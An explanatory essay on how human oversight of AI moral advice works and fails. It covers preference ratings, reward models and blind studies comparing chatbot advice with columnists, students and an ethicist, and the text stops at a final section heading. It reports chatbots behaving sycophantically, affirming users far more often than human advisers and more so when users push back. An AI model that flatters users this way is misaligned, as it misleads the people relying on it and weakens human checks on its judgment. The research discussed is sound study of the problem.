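# Human oversight of moral judgment when people prefer the model's ethics

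## How people's moral judgments are used to check language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. People ask them moral questions, among other things, and get fluent answers with reasons and recommendations.

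Human oversight is how people check, correct and steer what an AI system says or does. On moral questions, most oversight depends at some point on a person's own sense of right and wrong. People use that sense when they compare a model's answers during training, when they write the principles that developers train the model to follow, and when they read the model's advice and decide what to do with it.

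A woman who finds out that a close friend's partner is having an affair might ask a chatbot whether to tell the friend. Readers send similar questions to advice columns.

### Comparing answers

Long before the user asks her question, the developer has the model write two answers to a similar one. One advises her to tell the friend soon, in private, and to stick to what she saw. The other advises her to speak to the partner first and give him a week to confess. A rater reads both and picks the better one, and this choice is called a preference rating.

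A single rating is of little use, so developers collect many ratings on many kinds of questions and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Raters could never read every answer, so the reward model scores each new one in their place. Training then shifts the language model towards answers that score high.

The reward model has only the texts and the record of which ones people picked, with no information about the friend, the affair or what happened after anyone revealed it. If raters tended to pick answers that opened with a line of sympathy for the writer, the reward model will give higher scores to sympathetic answers, whether or not they contained better advice.

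### Writing the principles

Developers also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. Such a document sets out general principles, such as being honest or leaving a decision to the person who has to live with it. It doesn't cover affairs specifically, so somebody must still work out how to answer this woman honestly.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a round of training meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or wants, in conversations about relationships. Staff built artificial relationship scenarios and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the responses for how well they followed the constitution. People did not choose between the responses, but they had earlier written the constitution and decided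 what counts as sycophancy, which includes an unwillingness to push back and praise out of proportion to an idea's merit.

The next model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance, although Anthropic could not say how much of the drop came from the new training data. It is also easier to agree on what is wrong with a chatbot's advice than on what it should advise instead. Most people will accept that a chatbot should not call the friend's partner a liar after hearing one side of the story, but Anthropic still lists what good guidance is, and how to measure it, among its open questions.

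### Acting on the advice

The woman herself is the last check on the answer, and often the only person who will read it. In some ways she is better placed to judge it than any rater because she knows the friend, but she also has a stake in the matter and has told only her side.

Arguing with the chatbot may not help her much. In the same study, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% elsewhere. A conscientious checker ought to challenge an adviser, but the rate of sycophancy was 18% where users pushed back, against 9% where they did not.

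How much people check the model's judgment at this stage varies. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some users described thinking through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot, and several valued the chance to step back from their first emotional reaction. These users still made the judgment themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by contrast, describes long conversations, some of more than 200 exchanges, in which users repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing. They received definite verdicts on their spending, dating and careers, and frequently adopted these as their own standards, at which point they had more or less stopped overseeing the model.

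Developers also cannot assume that an answer they approved in testing is the advice people will get. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the whole sum to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in live conversations, the average suggested donation was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model's advice became similar to the human advisers' because it accommodated the user's view.

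### How many people ask

Surveys from 2026 suggest that between about a tenth and a quarter of American adults have asked a chatbot for personal advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage*, an April poll, 25% had asked for advice on a personal matter, while 50% had not and would not consider it. Quinnipiac University (2026) got 15% in March. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey, found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI in the past six months for entertainment, company or other personal purposes. Of this group, 38% had asked for advice on relationships, friendships or life choices, which is about 10% of adults online. The results probably differ partly because Elon counted only the past six months, while YouGov asked whether people had ever done it.

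Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten US adults, and one in five of those under 30, turn to chatbots for emotional support, which is a related use.

None of these figures measures moral advice specifically. The Elon survey comes closest, with 53% of its personal users agreeing that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, also asked whether AI "makes moral judgments about right and wrong". Among the same users, 42% agreed and 28% disagreed.

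Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and only 12% never did. But 87% of the participants used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week, so these figures describe frequent users rather than the national population.

Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and classed roughly 6% of those as requests for personal guidance. Relationships made up 12% of that guidance. Ethics was a separate category outside the four largest, so it made up less than 11%. This understates the moral content, probably by a lot, because the company assigned each conversation to its most prominent topic. The woman's question about the affair would almost certainly have gone under relationships, and a question about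 whether to report a colleague would have gone under careers.

People who often ask chatbots for moral advice also tend to be more religious than others, so they aren't a random sample of the public. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which 695 Americans said how often they seek moral advice from an AI chatbot. Their answers correlated modestly with how religious they called themselves (0.21 in one study and 0.27 in the other) and with how often they prayed and attended services (0.31 and 0.33). (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The pattern held after the researchers allowed for age, education, income and politics.

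Most of the association between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice was explained by a general habit of seeking such advice, including from friends, family and other secular sources. A smaller part was explained by trust in chatbots as a moral authority, although in the second study the link between religious practice and that trust faded once the analysis accounted for demographic differences. Zheng and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they cannot show that religion causes the habit, and they cannot determine from their correlations what share of believers ask. The finding about trust matters for oversight because the people who consult chatbots most on moral matters may include many who already grant them some authority, and these same people check the advice when it is in use.

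### Why there is no answer key

If a language model is asked for 17 times 24, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the only right answer is 408. If it is asked for a program that sorts a list, a programmer can run the program on a thousand lists and see whether they come out in order. The results of these checks don't depend on whether the rater is tired or charmed by a confident explanation.

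There is no test for whether someone should tell a friend about her partner's affair, and even the outcome would not settle the question. The friend might be grateful, or she might take her partner's side and end the friendship, and telling her could still have been right. Nobody can find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Asking more people a moral question does not produce an answer key. In YouGov's *Telling a Friend*, a US poll from December 2024, 31% said they would definitely tell a close friend whose partner was cheating and 28% said they probably would; 17% probably would not, 9% definitely would not, and 16% were unsure. Women were slightly more likely than men to say they would tell (62% against 55%). The gap by age was much larger in an earlier British poll, YouGov's *Older people are far more reluctant than younger Brits*, in which 81% of those aged 18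 to 24 said they would tell, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. These polls asked what people would do, which can differ from what they think is right, since many people believe they ought to speak up but know they would lose their nerve. Still, a developer who hired British students as raters would quite possibly end up with a different reward model from one who hired British people over 65, whereas the correct answer to an arithmetic problem does not depend on who the raters are.

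Researchers who test models on moral questions also face cases with no agreed answer. For *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) took disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, and kept only posts on which no verdict had won more than 60% of the votes. They generated 690 everyday questions from these posts and put them to four models. Because there was no correct verdict to mark against, they recorded whether each response gave a verdict at all. None of the models refused any question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time. The two human annotators reached only moderate agreement on whether responses gave a verdict.

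Even without an agreed answer key, some answers are clearly worse than others. Practically every rater would reject an answer that advised the woman to blackmail the partner, and anyone can verify whether an answer gets the facts of her message wrong. Judging is harder in the many cases where both answers are decent but differ in how they weigh the friend's right to know against the chance that the woman misread what she saw. Raters then have to rely on what seems right to them. Flattery is also easier in such cases. Maier and colleagues make this point about decisions such as how much to give to charity, where a sycophantic adviser can more readily justify whatever the user was inclined to do because no answer is objectively correct.

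### When the checker already prefers the model

In several studies, readers who did not know the source rated a model's moral advice as high as, or higher than, advice from newspaper columnists, a professional ethicist or students. The preference can also persist when people know the source. In the lottery experiment, participants were told truthfully whether they would be talking to a machine or a person, and they still rated the machine as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, by close to a standard deviation on each. The human advisers were other participants with no special training. The chatbot also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and people judged advisers of either kind less manipulative the more they agreed.

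A rater who compares a model's answer about the affair with an ethicist's may prefer the model's because it is better. For example, it may take the friend's children into account or suggest kinder words. But the rater may also prefer it only because it is smoother or takes the woman's side. The preference rating is the same in either case, because it records perceived moral quality, which is how good the advice seems to its reader. A developer who wants to know how good the advice is has to find out some other way.

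A developer could check a disputed arithmetic answer against an answer key. For an ethical question, the obvious substitute is an expert's answer, but the rater has just rejected that answer. Anyone who overrules the rater needs a reason beyond finding the ethicist's answer more convincing, since that is only one more reader's impression.

The three places where people judge are also less independent than they look. If raters reward a persuasive style, the language model learns it through the reward model, and the woman who reads the result is likely to be susceptible to the same style because she is much the same sort of reader as the raters. People who write principles have one advantage. They can decide what a good answer about the affair must take into account before a well-written answer can win them over. They lose some of that advantage when they judge whether the principles are working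 by reading the model's answers.

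## Blind comparisons of model advice with that of columnists, an ethicist and students

Most of the evidence that readers prefer a model's moral writing comes from three studies that used blind ratings, in which people judge a text's quality without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took their human answers from ten advice columns. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, took theirs from philosophy students. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared a model with ordinary Americans and, separately, with the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times.

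The students were beginners, and only one of the ten columns specialises in ethics. This makes the three comparisons weaker evidence that readers rate chatbots above human experts, though people often cite them together for that claim. The table shows whose advice each one compared.

| Study | Model | Human writers | What they wrote | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ten advice columns | Replies to 50 readers' questions | 404, then 401 |
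| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Undergraduates (best answers from a class of 68) | Explanations of why ten acts are or are not wrong | 286 |
| Dillion and colleagues, first study | GPT-3.5-turbo | Ordinary Americans | Moral explanations | 501 |
| Dillion and colleagues, second study | GPT-4o | Kwame Anthony Appiah of The Ethicist | Advice on 50 dilemmas | 900 |

The models in these comparisons are all old, dating from 2023 and 2024. By the middle of 2026, Zhu and Lazar (2026) were using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to test how well models analyse moral cases in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* A newer model would probably do at least as well with the same raters, but the exact margins apply only to the models tested.

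### Ten advice columns

Howe and colleagues wanted to know whether ChatGPT could match people who were trying to be kind. In an earlier comparison, readers had preferred a chatbot's answers to those of doctors on a medical forum, but the doctors' answers averaged 52 words and mostly conveyed medical information. Advice columnists seemed a fairer test because sympathy is part of their job.

The researchers picked five questions at random from each column, all published between November 2019 and June 2023. On 14 June 2023 they put each question to GPT-4 in a fresh session, asked it only to respond, and kept the first reply. They deleted anything that revealed the author, such as a remark that the writer was a chatbot.

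Each rater saw one question with both answers and chose which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. Raters could not choose a tie. They were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. About 400 raters were spread over 50 questions, so only about eight judged each one. That is enough to compare the two sources overall, but not to find out which kinds of question the columnists handled better.

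ChatGPT won on all five qualities. However, its answers averaged 281 words against the columnists' 142, and a longer answer has an advantage when raters are asked which is more complete. Howe and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with 401 raters, this time telling GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had. The average lengths were almost the same (143 words against 142), and ChatGPT still won on all five qualities.

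The researchers plotted the size of the preference without printing the percentages, but their test statistics for the second survey correspond to about 73% of raters calling ChatGPT's answer better, about 77% calling it more complete and about 69% calling it more empathetic. Raters clearly preferred ChatGPT overall, although more than a quarter thought the columnist had written the better answer. The five qualities shouldn't count as five separate wins, because a rater who liked one answer probably ticked it for most of them.

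After these judgments, the raters learned that a computer had written one of the two answers and tried to identify it. In the first survey 54% chose correctly and in the second 49%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It is therefore unlikely that they had preferred ChatGPT's answers because they recognised them as machine-written and thought well of machines.

Howe and colleagues then asked whether the raters would want a human or a computer to answer a social dilemma of their own. In the first survey 77% chose a human, and in the second 85% did. The raters never found out that the answer they had just preferred was usually the computer's, and the researchers point out that they might have been more willing to use ChatGPT if they had. People may also want something from an adviser besides a good answer. Researchers at Penn State found a similar split with empathy, which they discuss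 in the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* of October 2026. People rated AI-generated empathetic responses higher than human ones, yet still preferred to receive human empathy.

It is less clear how much of this concerns morality, because Miss Manners answers questions about etiquette, Ask a Manager answers questions about work, and many of their letters involve no serious moral conflict. The Ethicist supplied only five of the 50 questions, so about 40 people in each survey compared ChatGPT with a moral philosopher.

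Columnists also have to keep a large audience interested, often in a house style that can be brisk or funny at the letter writer's expense, whereas ChatGPT wrote only for the person asking. A columnist who met the same person privately might be gentler and would certainly have room to say more. Howe and colleagues showed that people prefer ChatGPT's replies to the ones the columnists published, which doesn't establish that ChatGPT is the better adviser.

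### The moral Turing test

Aharoni and colleagues began with the older question of how to tell whether a machine has moral intelligence when people disagree about what is moral. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested a way around a similar difficulty with a test that doesn't require anyone to define intelligence first. In the Turing test, a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

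In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is restricted to morality. If judges could not distinguish a machine from a person, the machine would qualify as a moral agent, at least by some definitions. But Allen and his colleagues noticed that a machine might fail because its answers were consistently wiser than a person's, which would let the judge spot it immediately.

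They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether one of the two is less moral instead of guessing who is who. The machine passes if it is not judged less moral. This solves the problem of the machine that is too good. However, the experimenter can check whether a guess about the source is right but has no answer key for which answer is more moral, so the test depends on the sort of moral opinion that the original version was designed to avoid.

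Some philosophers object to both versions. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that the test measures how someone talks about morality, when what matters is how they act. A person can correctly say that it is good to help people in need and never help anyone. Allen and his colleagues suggested giving judges descriptions of what the person and the machine did, but Thomas and Hussain reply that a description of an action is not an action. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, would replace the test with verification, in which designers build a system so that other people can inspect the norms behind its decisions.

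The objection is weaker against a machine that only gives advice, because advice is itself talk. But it still has some force, since a model that explains very well why honesty matters may then flatter the person it is advising, and judges could not tell this from the explanation.

### Students and the ten transgressions

Aharoni and colleagues ran modified versions of both tests with a sample of Americans chosen to match the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. They report 299 participants in their abstract, but they excluded 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks and analyzed the remaining 286.

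Each participant read ten pairs of short passages, and each passage explained why somebody's act was or was not wrong. Half the acts caused harm, such as shooting a dog or hitting a pizza delivery boy, and the other half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. The study therefore compared moral explanations rather than advice, since nobody in the scenarios was deciding what to do.

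The human passages came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. Two trained raters selected the best student answer to each scenario, partly by how far they agreed with it, whereas the researchers used GPT-4's first answer. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters because its original answers were much longer than the students', but its passages still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. They also corrected the grammar in both sets and removed phrases like "In my opinion", which had opened nearly all of GPT-4's answers.

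For each pair, participants answered ten questions about quality, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more. They could choose either passage or say they had no preference. The researchers then took the number of times each participant had chosen the student and subtracted it from the number of times they had chosen GPT-4, so that a score of 10 would mean choosing GPT-4 in every pair. (In the paper the scores run the other way, with negative numbers favouring GPT-4.)

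| Quality | Median lead for GPT-4, out of ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3 |
| Rational | 2 |
| Agreement with the response | 2 |
| Trustworthy | 1 |
| Virtuous | 1 |
| A better person | 1 |
| Fair | 1 |
| Compassionate | 0 |
| Emotional | 0 |
| Biased | 0 |

GPT-4's lead was statistically reliable on the first seven qualities and absent on the last three. Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, but this refers to how consistently participants favored GPT-4, and they favored it only slightly. The median score was 1, the score of someone who found GPT-4 more virtuous in five pairs and the student more virtuous in four, with no preference in the last.

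The average difference in compassion was almost zero, whereas Howe and colleagues' raters had found ChatGPT clearly more empathetic than the columnists. The different tasks probably explain much of this contrast. People who write to advice columns are usually upset, and a reply can acknowledge that, but an explanation of why it is wrong to set a fire leaves little room for warmth.

One pair of passages concerned a man who hopes to get money for drugs, follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man", and GPT-4 called the act "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Both passages condemn the robber, and both assume that he is an addict, which the scenario doesn't state. The student also describes the victim as hard-working, though nothing in the scenario suggests this.

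Since the verdicts are the same, a reader who prefers one of these passages must be responding to the reasons or the wording. GPT-4's version names what was violated, a right to safety, and many philosophers would consider this better than saying that someone got hurt. It also sounds more educated. The participants' ratings can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the wording, but *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the study, argues that the wording explains the preference.

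The lead was larger for acts that caused harm, such as shooting a dog, than for breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given more impartial and nuanced reasons in the cases of harm, though there is also more to say about such acts.

Very few participants suspected a machine while they were rating the passages. When the researchers asked who they thought had written them, 153 said undergraduates and only seven named a non-human source. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it in all ten pairs.

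They did this fairly well. 80.1% of participants did better than chance, meaning they were right more than half of the time, and about 71% of all guesses across the ten pairs were correct. Participants were right most often about the passage on trying on a shirt in a store (82%) and least often about the one on setting a fire (58%). In *A moral Turing test* (2026), detection was likewise better than chance but below 75%.

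GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary moral Turing test but passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues think the quality of its answers may have helped participants identify it, as Allen and his co-authors had expected would happen with a good enough machine. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, at 70% each, although people are not always good at explaining how they guessed.

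It is odd that Aharoni and colleagues' participants could identify GPT-4 when Howe and colleagues' raters could not. Practice may explain the difference. Aharoni and colleagues' participants saw ten passages by the same model and had read them all once before they started guessing, whereas Howe and colleagues' raters saw only one pair. Professional columnists may also write more like ChatGPT than first-year students do. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, suggest that GPT-4 may have stood out against the students because nobody had told it to write like a human expert. That explanation is less likely than practice, because nobody had told it to do so in the columnist study either.

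Aharoni and colleagues did not conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They note that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They worry that people will act on bad advice from a system that talks convincingly about ethics without understanding it.

### Ordinary Americans and a professional ethicist

Of the three groups, only Dillion and colleagues devoted a whole study to a comparison with a recognised expert. Before that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they had 501 American adults rate moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small.

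In the second study, the researchers compared Appiah's published answers to 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist with GPT-4o's advice on the same dilemmas. Appiah teaches philosophy and law at New York University, so this time the human writer was a professional ethicist. The 900 raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than his. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, describe GPT-4o's advantage as slight.

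Ratings of nuance did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and Appiah. One might have expected a philosopher to do best on this measure, since much of the skill in answering such letters lies in noticing how a case differs from the usual one. GPT-4o's answers may have identified as many of these differences as Appiah's did, or Appiah may have made finer distinctions that the raters missed or did not care for. Ratings of perceived nuance cannot distinguish between these explanations.

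Later accounts have been imprecise about what Dillion and colleagues did. Schröder and colleagues and Meincke and colleagues both imply that GPT-4o also outperformed the ordinary Americans, but according to The Decoder, that model was GPT-3.5-turbo. Schröder and colleagues add that GPT-4o showed high alignment across cultures, which is hard to reconcile with a study whose participants were all American. The Decoder itself wrote in its headline that the model outperformed "human experts", but the study included only one expert.

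The paper's claim about expertise became more modest before publication. An early version, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, credited language models with having "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The title of the published article refers only to perceived moral expertise. The change matters because readers can overestimate or underestimate a writer's moral expertise, meaning reliably better moral judgment or reasoning than most people have.

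GPT-4o may also have seen some of Appiah's answers in its training data. Meincke and colleagues point out that the period this data covers overlaps at least partly with the dates of the columns. If his answers were included, GPT-4o could have given the raters Appiah's own best points in friendlier language. The same could have happened with some of the older questions in the columnist study. This overlap is probably not the main explanation, though, because Meincke and colleagues used only columns published after GPT-4's release, and their readers did not prefer Appiah either.

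### What the raters had to go on

The texts were short in at least two of the studies. A columnist's answer was about 140 words long, and a student's passage was a few sentences. Raters can easily tell from such a short text whether the writer is clear and considerate, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the writer has overlooked something, especially if they haven't thought about the problem independently.

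The studies also allowed only one exchange, so neither the models nor the human writers could ask questions. If the woman who discovered that her friend's partner was having an affair asked a sensible acquaintance whether to tell her friend, the acquaintance would probably first ask what exactly she saw. The studies did not test how well the models or the writers would have used her answer. This limitation may not explain the preference, since participants in the lottery experiment of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* also found a chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than an untrained human adviser.

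The raters also had nothing at stake, since they did not know the people in the letters and would never find out what happened to them. In one respect this makes them better judges than the letter writer, who may want permission more than advice. But someone who has to act on the advice has a reason to look for flaws in a pleasant answer, and a paid rater has no such reason.

Most of the people who judged the advice were American. Aharoni and colleagues used an American sample, as did Dillion and colleagues, and Mechanical Turk's workers are mostly American. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training may have given it a Western outlook, and that the students also came from a Western population. Readers elsewhere might have disliked both passages.

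These conditions are artificial for someone seeking advice but quite close to those in which a developer's raters work. The blind comparisons are therefore better evidence of what such raters are likely to reward than of how the advice would work in somebody's life.

### Marcus's objection

In the Scientific American article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a crowd's preference is a poor reason to rank a chatbot above Appiah. Ethical dilemmas often have no straightforward right answer, and Appiah thinks long and seriously about his answers. Someone who reads one quickly may find it hard to accept for reasons that are not flaws in the answer. Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average verdict of "crowd workers casually evaluating a situation" is more reliable than Appiah's.

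The working conditions in these studies lend Marcus some support. Aharoni and colleagues paid each participant $3 to make a hundred judgments of quality, then guess the source ten times and explain each guess in writing. Few people would think for long about the ethics of wearing a T-shirt to a funeral when given that much work for so little pay.

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, takes nearly the opposite view in the same article. He considers the moral reasoning of language models "way better" than that of an average person, because a person can only learn from so many books and social experiences while a model has the internet. This does not really answer Marcus, who compared models with Appiah rather than the average person. Having read more also does not show that a person or a model weighs the considerations well in a particular case.

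A better reply is that the ratings don't need to support the conclusion Marcus attacks. Meincke and Terwiesch, who compared GPT-4 with the same column, told Knowledge at Wharton that they were testing only whether readers find the model's advice useful. Finding that out requires asking readers, including hasty ones, since many people read advice in a hurry. And an adviser whose sound, careful answer puts readers off has failed at part of the job.

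There is also some evidence that haste does not fully explain the preference for GPT-4's advice. Meincke and colleagues excluded responses given in under 20 seconds, though that is a low threshold, and they included a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When these experts chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's without knowing which was which, they picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. But only 11 experts made this choice, and the result is statistically compatible with experts in general favouring Appiah by about two to one.

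The reply defends the finding that readers liked the model's advice, but Marcus's main point still holds, because the studies cannot show that GPT-4o's answers were better than Appiah's. They also don't show that Appiah's were better. Long reflection is a good reason to take an answer seriously, but philosophers who have thought for decades still disagree, and Appiah may well have got some of the 50 dilemmas wrong.

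Marcus was talking about a newspaper columnist, but his objection applies equally to the quick judgments by paid strangers that developers use to train their models.

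## How the known source, length and style of advice shape the preference

A reader may prefer a chatbot's answer to a columnist's because the advice seems better, or because the answer is longer and smoother, as chatbot answers often are. Readers who think they know who wrote an answer may also judge it partly by its source.

Researchers can test the effect of the source quite cleanly by changing only what they tell readers about a text's author. They can also hold length constant fairly easily. Style is harder to isolate, because rewording moral advice tends to change its substance.

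### The same advice with the author named or hidden

Meincke and colleagues tested the effect of the source with 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist. They began in the autumn of 2023 with a pilot in which nobody knew who had written each piece of advice. The participants were 100 laypeople from Prolific (a site that recruits paid research participants), 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school and the 17 members of the panel of academics and clergy who responded.

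Some participants in each group rated the usefulness of single answers from 1 to 7, and GPT-4's answers scored about as high as Appiah's. The rest saw both answers and chose the more useful one. Laypeople chose GPT-4's answer 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%, but only the laypeople's preference was statistically reliable. These results are compatible because someone who gives both answers a five may still slightly prefer one when forced to choose.

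Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts find the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but only six experts used the rating scale, which is too few to establish this.

For the main experiment they recruited 642 laypeople, divided them at random into three groups and gave each person five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
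| The dilemma and both answers, with sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts. The seven-point difference between them is therefore a good measure of algorithm aversion, a preference for human over machine advice that the quality of the advice does not explain.

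The much bigger jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question changed along with the information. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second said which answer would be more useful to the person who had written in. A participant could easily find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to hear from a human, as most of the raters in the columnist study did. Meincke and colleagues had predicted that people would warm to the AI once they saw how good its advice was, and the increase is consistent with that prediction. They had planned to ask the second and third groups which source they would prefer to follow, and they acknowledge that the new wording may account for some of the change.

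The 27.4% is also not a clean measure of algorithm aversion, because people who have seen neither answer may just be guessing that a human expert would give the better one. Meincke and colleagues also describe the 46.3% of blind choices that went to Appiah as remaining algorithm aversion. This can't be right, because those participants didn't know which answer came from a machine. They probably just preferred his advice.

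Participants who saw the advice also rated it, and labelling the source seems to have helped Appiah more than it hurt GPT-4. Based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, his answers averaged about 5.18 out of 7 when participants knew the source and 4.94 when they did not. GPT-4's averaged about 4.90 when the source was known and 5.05 when it was not, a difference too small to be reliable. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri describe a similar pattern from earlier research on advertising. Knowing who had written the material raised people's opinion of the human work relative to the AI's, but did not lower their opinion of the AI's. The term "algorithm aversion" may be slightly misleading, since the effect is partly a higher rating for human authors.

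The human's expertise also matters. A reader who learns that a professional ethicist wrote one answer has some reason to trust it more than the text alone would justify, because the other answer may contain a mistake the reader cannot see. The experiment cannot separate distrust of machines from respect for ethicists. A fourth group that saw the same answers, with Appiah's attributed to an ordinary person, would have helped to separate them.

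There are two reasons for some caution about the exact figures. Because of a programming error, participants never saw the attention checks that should have followed each dilemma, and inattentive people choosing at random would pull the results towards 50%. The blind preference for GPT-4 was also smaller here than among the pilot's laypeople (53.7% against 59.6%), although both groups came from Prolific and judged the same 20 dilemmas. I expect a new sample would give a result near the lower figure.

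Other experiments with labels have found even smaller effects. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied the label on relationship advice independently of its real author, so some participants read AI-generated advice labelled as human and others read human advice labelled as AI. Participants rated the AI's advice higher for overall quality whichever label it carried. However, 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task, and the researchers suspect that the label didn't make a strong enough impression. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label also made no detectable difference to how 2,610 people saw a sycophantic chatbot.

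People therefore favor advice only slightly less, if at all, when they know a machine wrote it. Labeling the advice as machine-written cannot be the reason they prefer it, and removing the label makes the preference slightly stronger.

### When readers guess the author

The effect of the source looks far larger in studies that let readers guess it. Garcia and colleagues used three kinds of scenario, 60 in all, that are well known in moral psychology. Some involve no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In "impersonal" dilemmas the harm is indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In "personal" dilemmas the person has to do the harm directly, for example by pushing somebody off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

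Thirty people and two OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered every scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. Other participants then read about 45 answers each. For each one, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, earning a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

The table shows whose answers they agreed with more, for the two models together.

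| Kind of scenario | Sorted by real author | Sorted by guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | People | Supposed people |
| Impersonal dilemma | No reliable difference | Supposed people |
| Personal dilemma | AI | Supposed people |

Garcia and colleagues see a paradox in the last row. In the hardest dilemmas, participants agreed more with the AI, but they also agreed more with whatever they believed came from a human, as if they liked the AI's reasoning but were unwilling to attribute it to an AI.

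The paradox is weaker than it looks, because neither model reliably produced both effects. In the personal dilemmas, participants reliably favoured answers that actually came from the AI only with davinci-003, and answers they believed were human only with davinci-002. The two effects appear together when the results for both models are pooled.

The AI's success with the personal dilemmas may also have a simpler explanation. Davinci-003 was less likely than the human writers to approve of doing harm directly, and participants tended to reject arguments for sacrificing one person to save several. They may therefore have agreed with the model because its answer was no. The measure of agreement can't test this, because it averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. Garcia and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate a text's moral position from its language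 and from readers' guesses about its author.

Participants agreed less with texts they thought an AI had written, which the researchers attribute to an anti-AI bias. But participants were not told who wrote each text, so their disagreement could have influenced their guesses instead. Someone who finds a justification cold or wrong-headed may conclude that a machine wrote it.

Some of the study's findings point that way. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement. In one set of answers, participants also took such words as a sign of AI authorship, although the models were no more inclined than people to approve of sacrificing one person for several. An argument that counts lives could both put readers off and seem mechanical, so disagreement and suspicion of AI authorship could occur together even if neither caused the other.

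Davinci-002 and davinci-003 belong to the GPT-3.5 generation and are now very old. Garcia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of that generation. They expect the effect of believed authorship to carry over to newer models because it depends on how people feel about AI, though they say this too needs testing.

### Clinicians and a Swedish advice column

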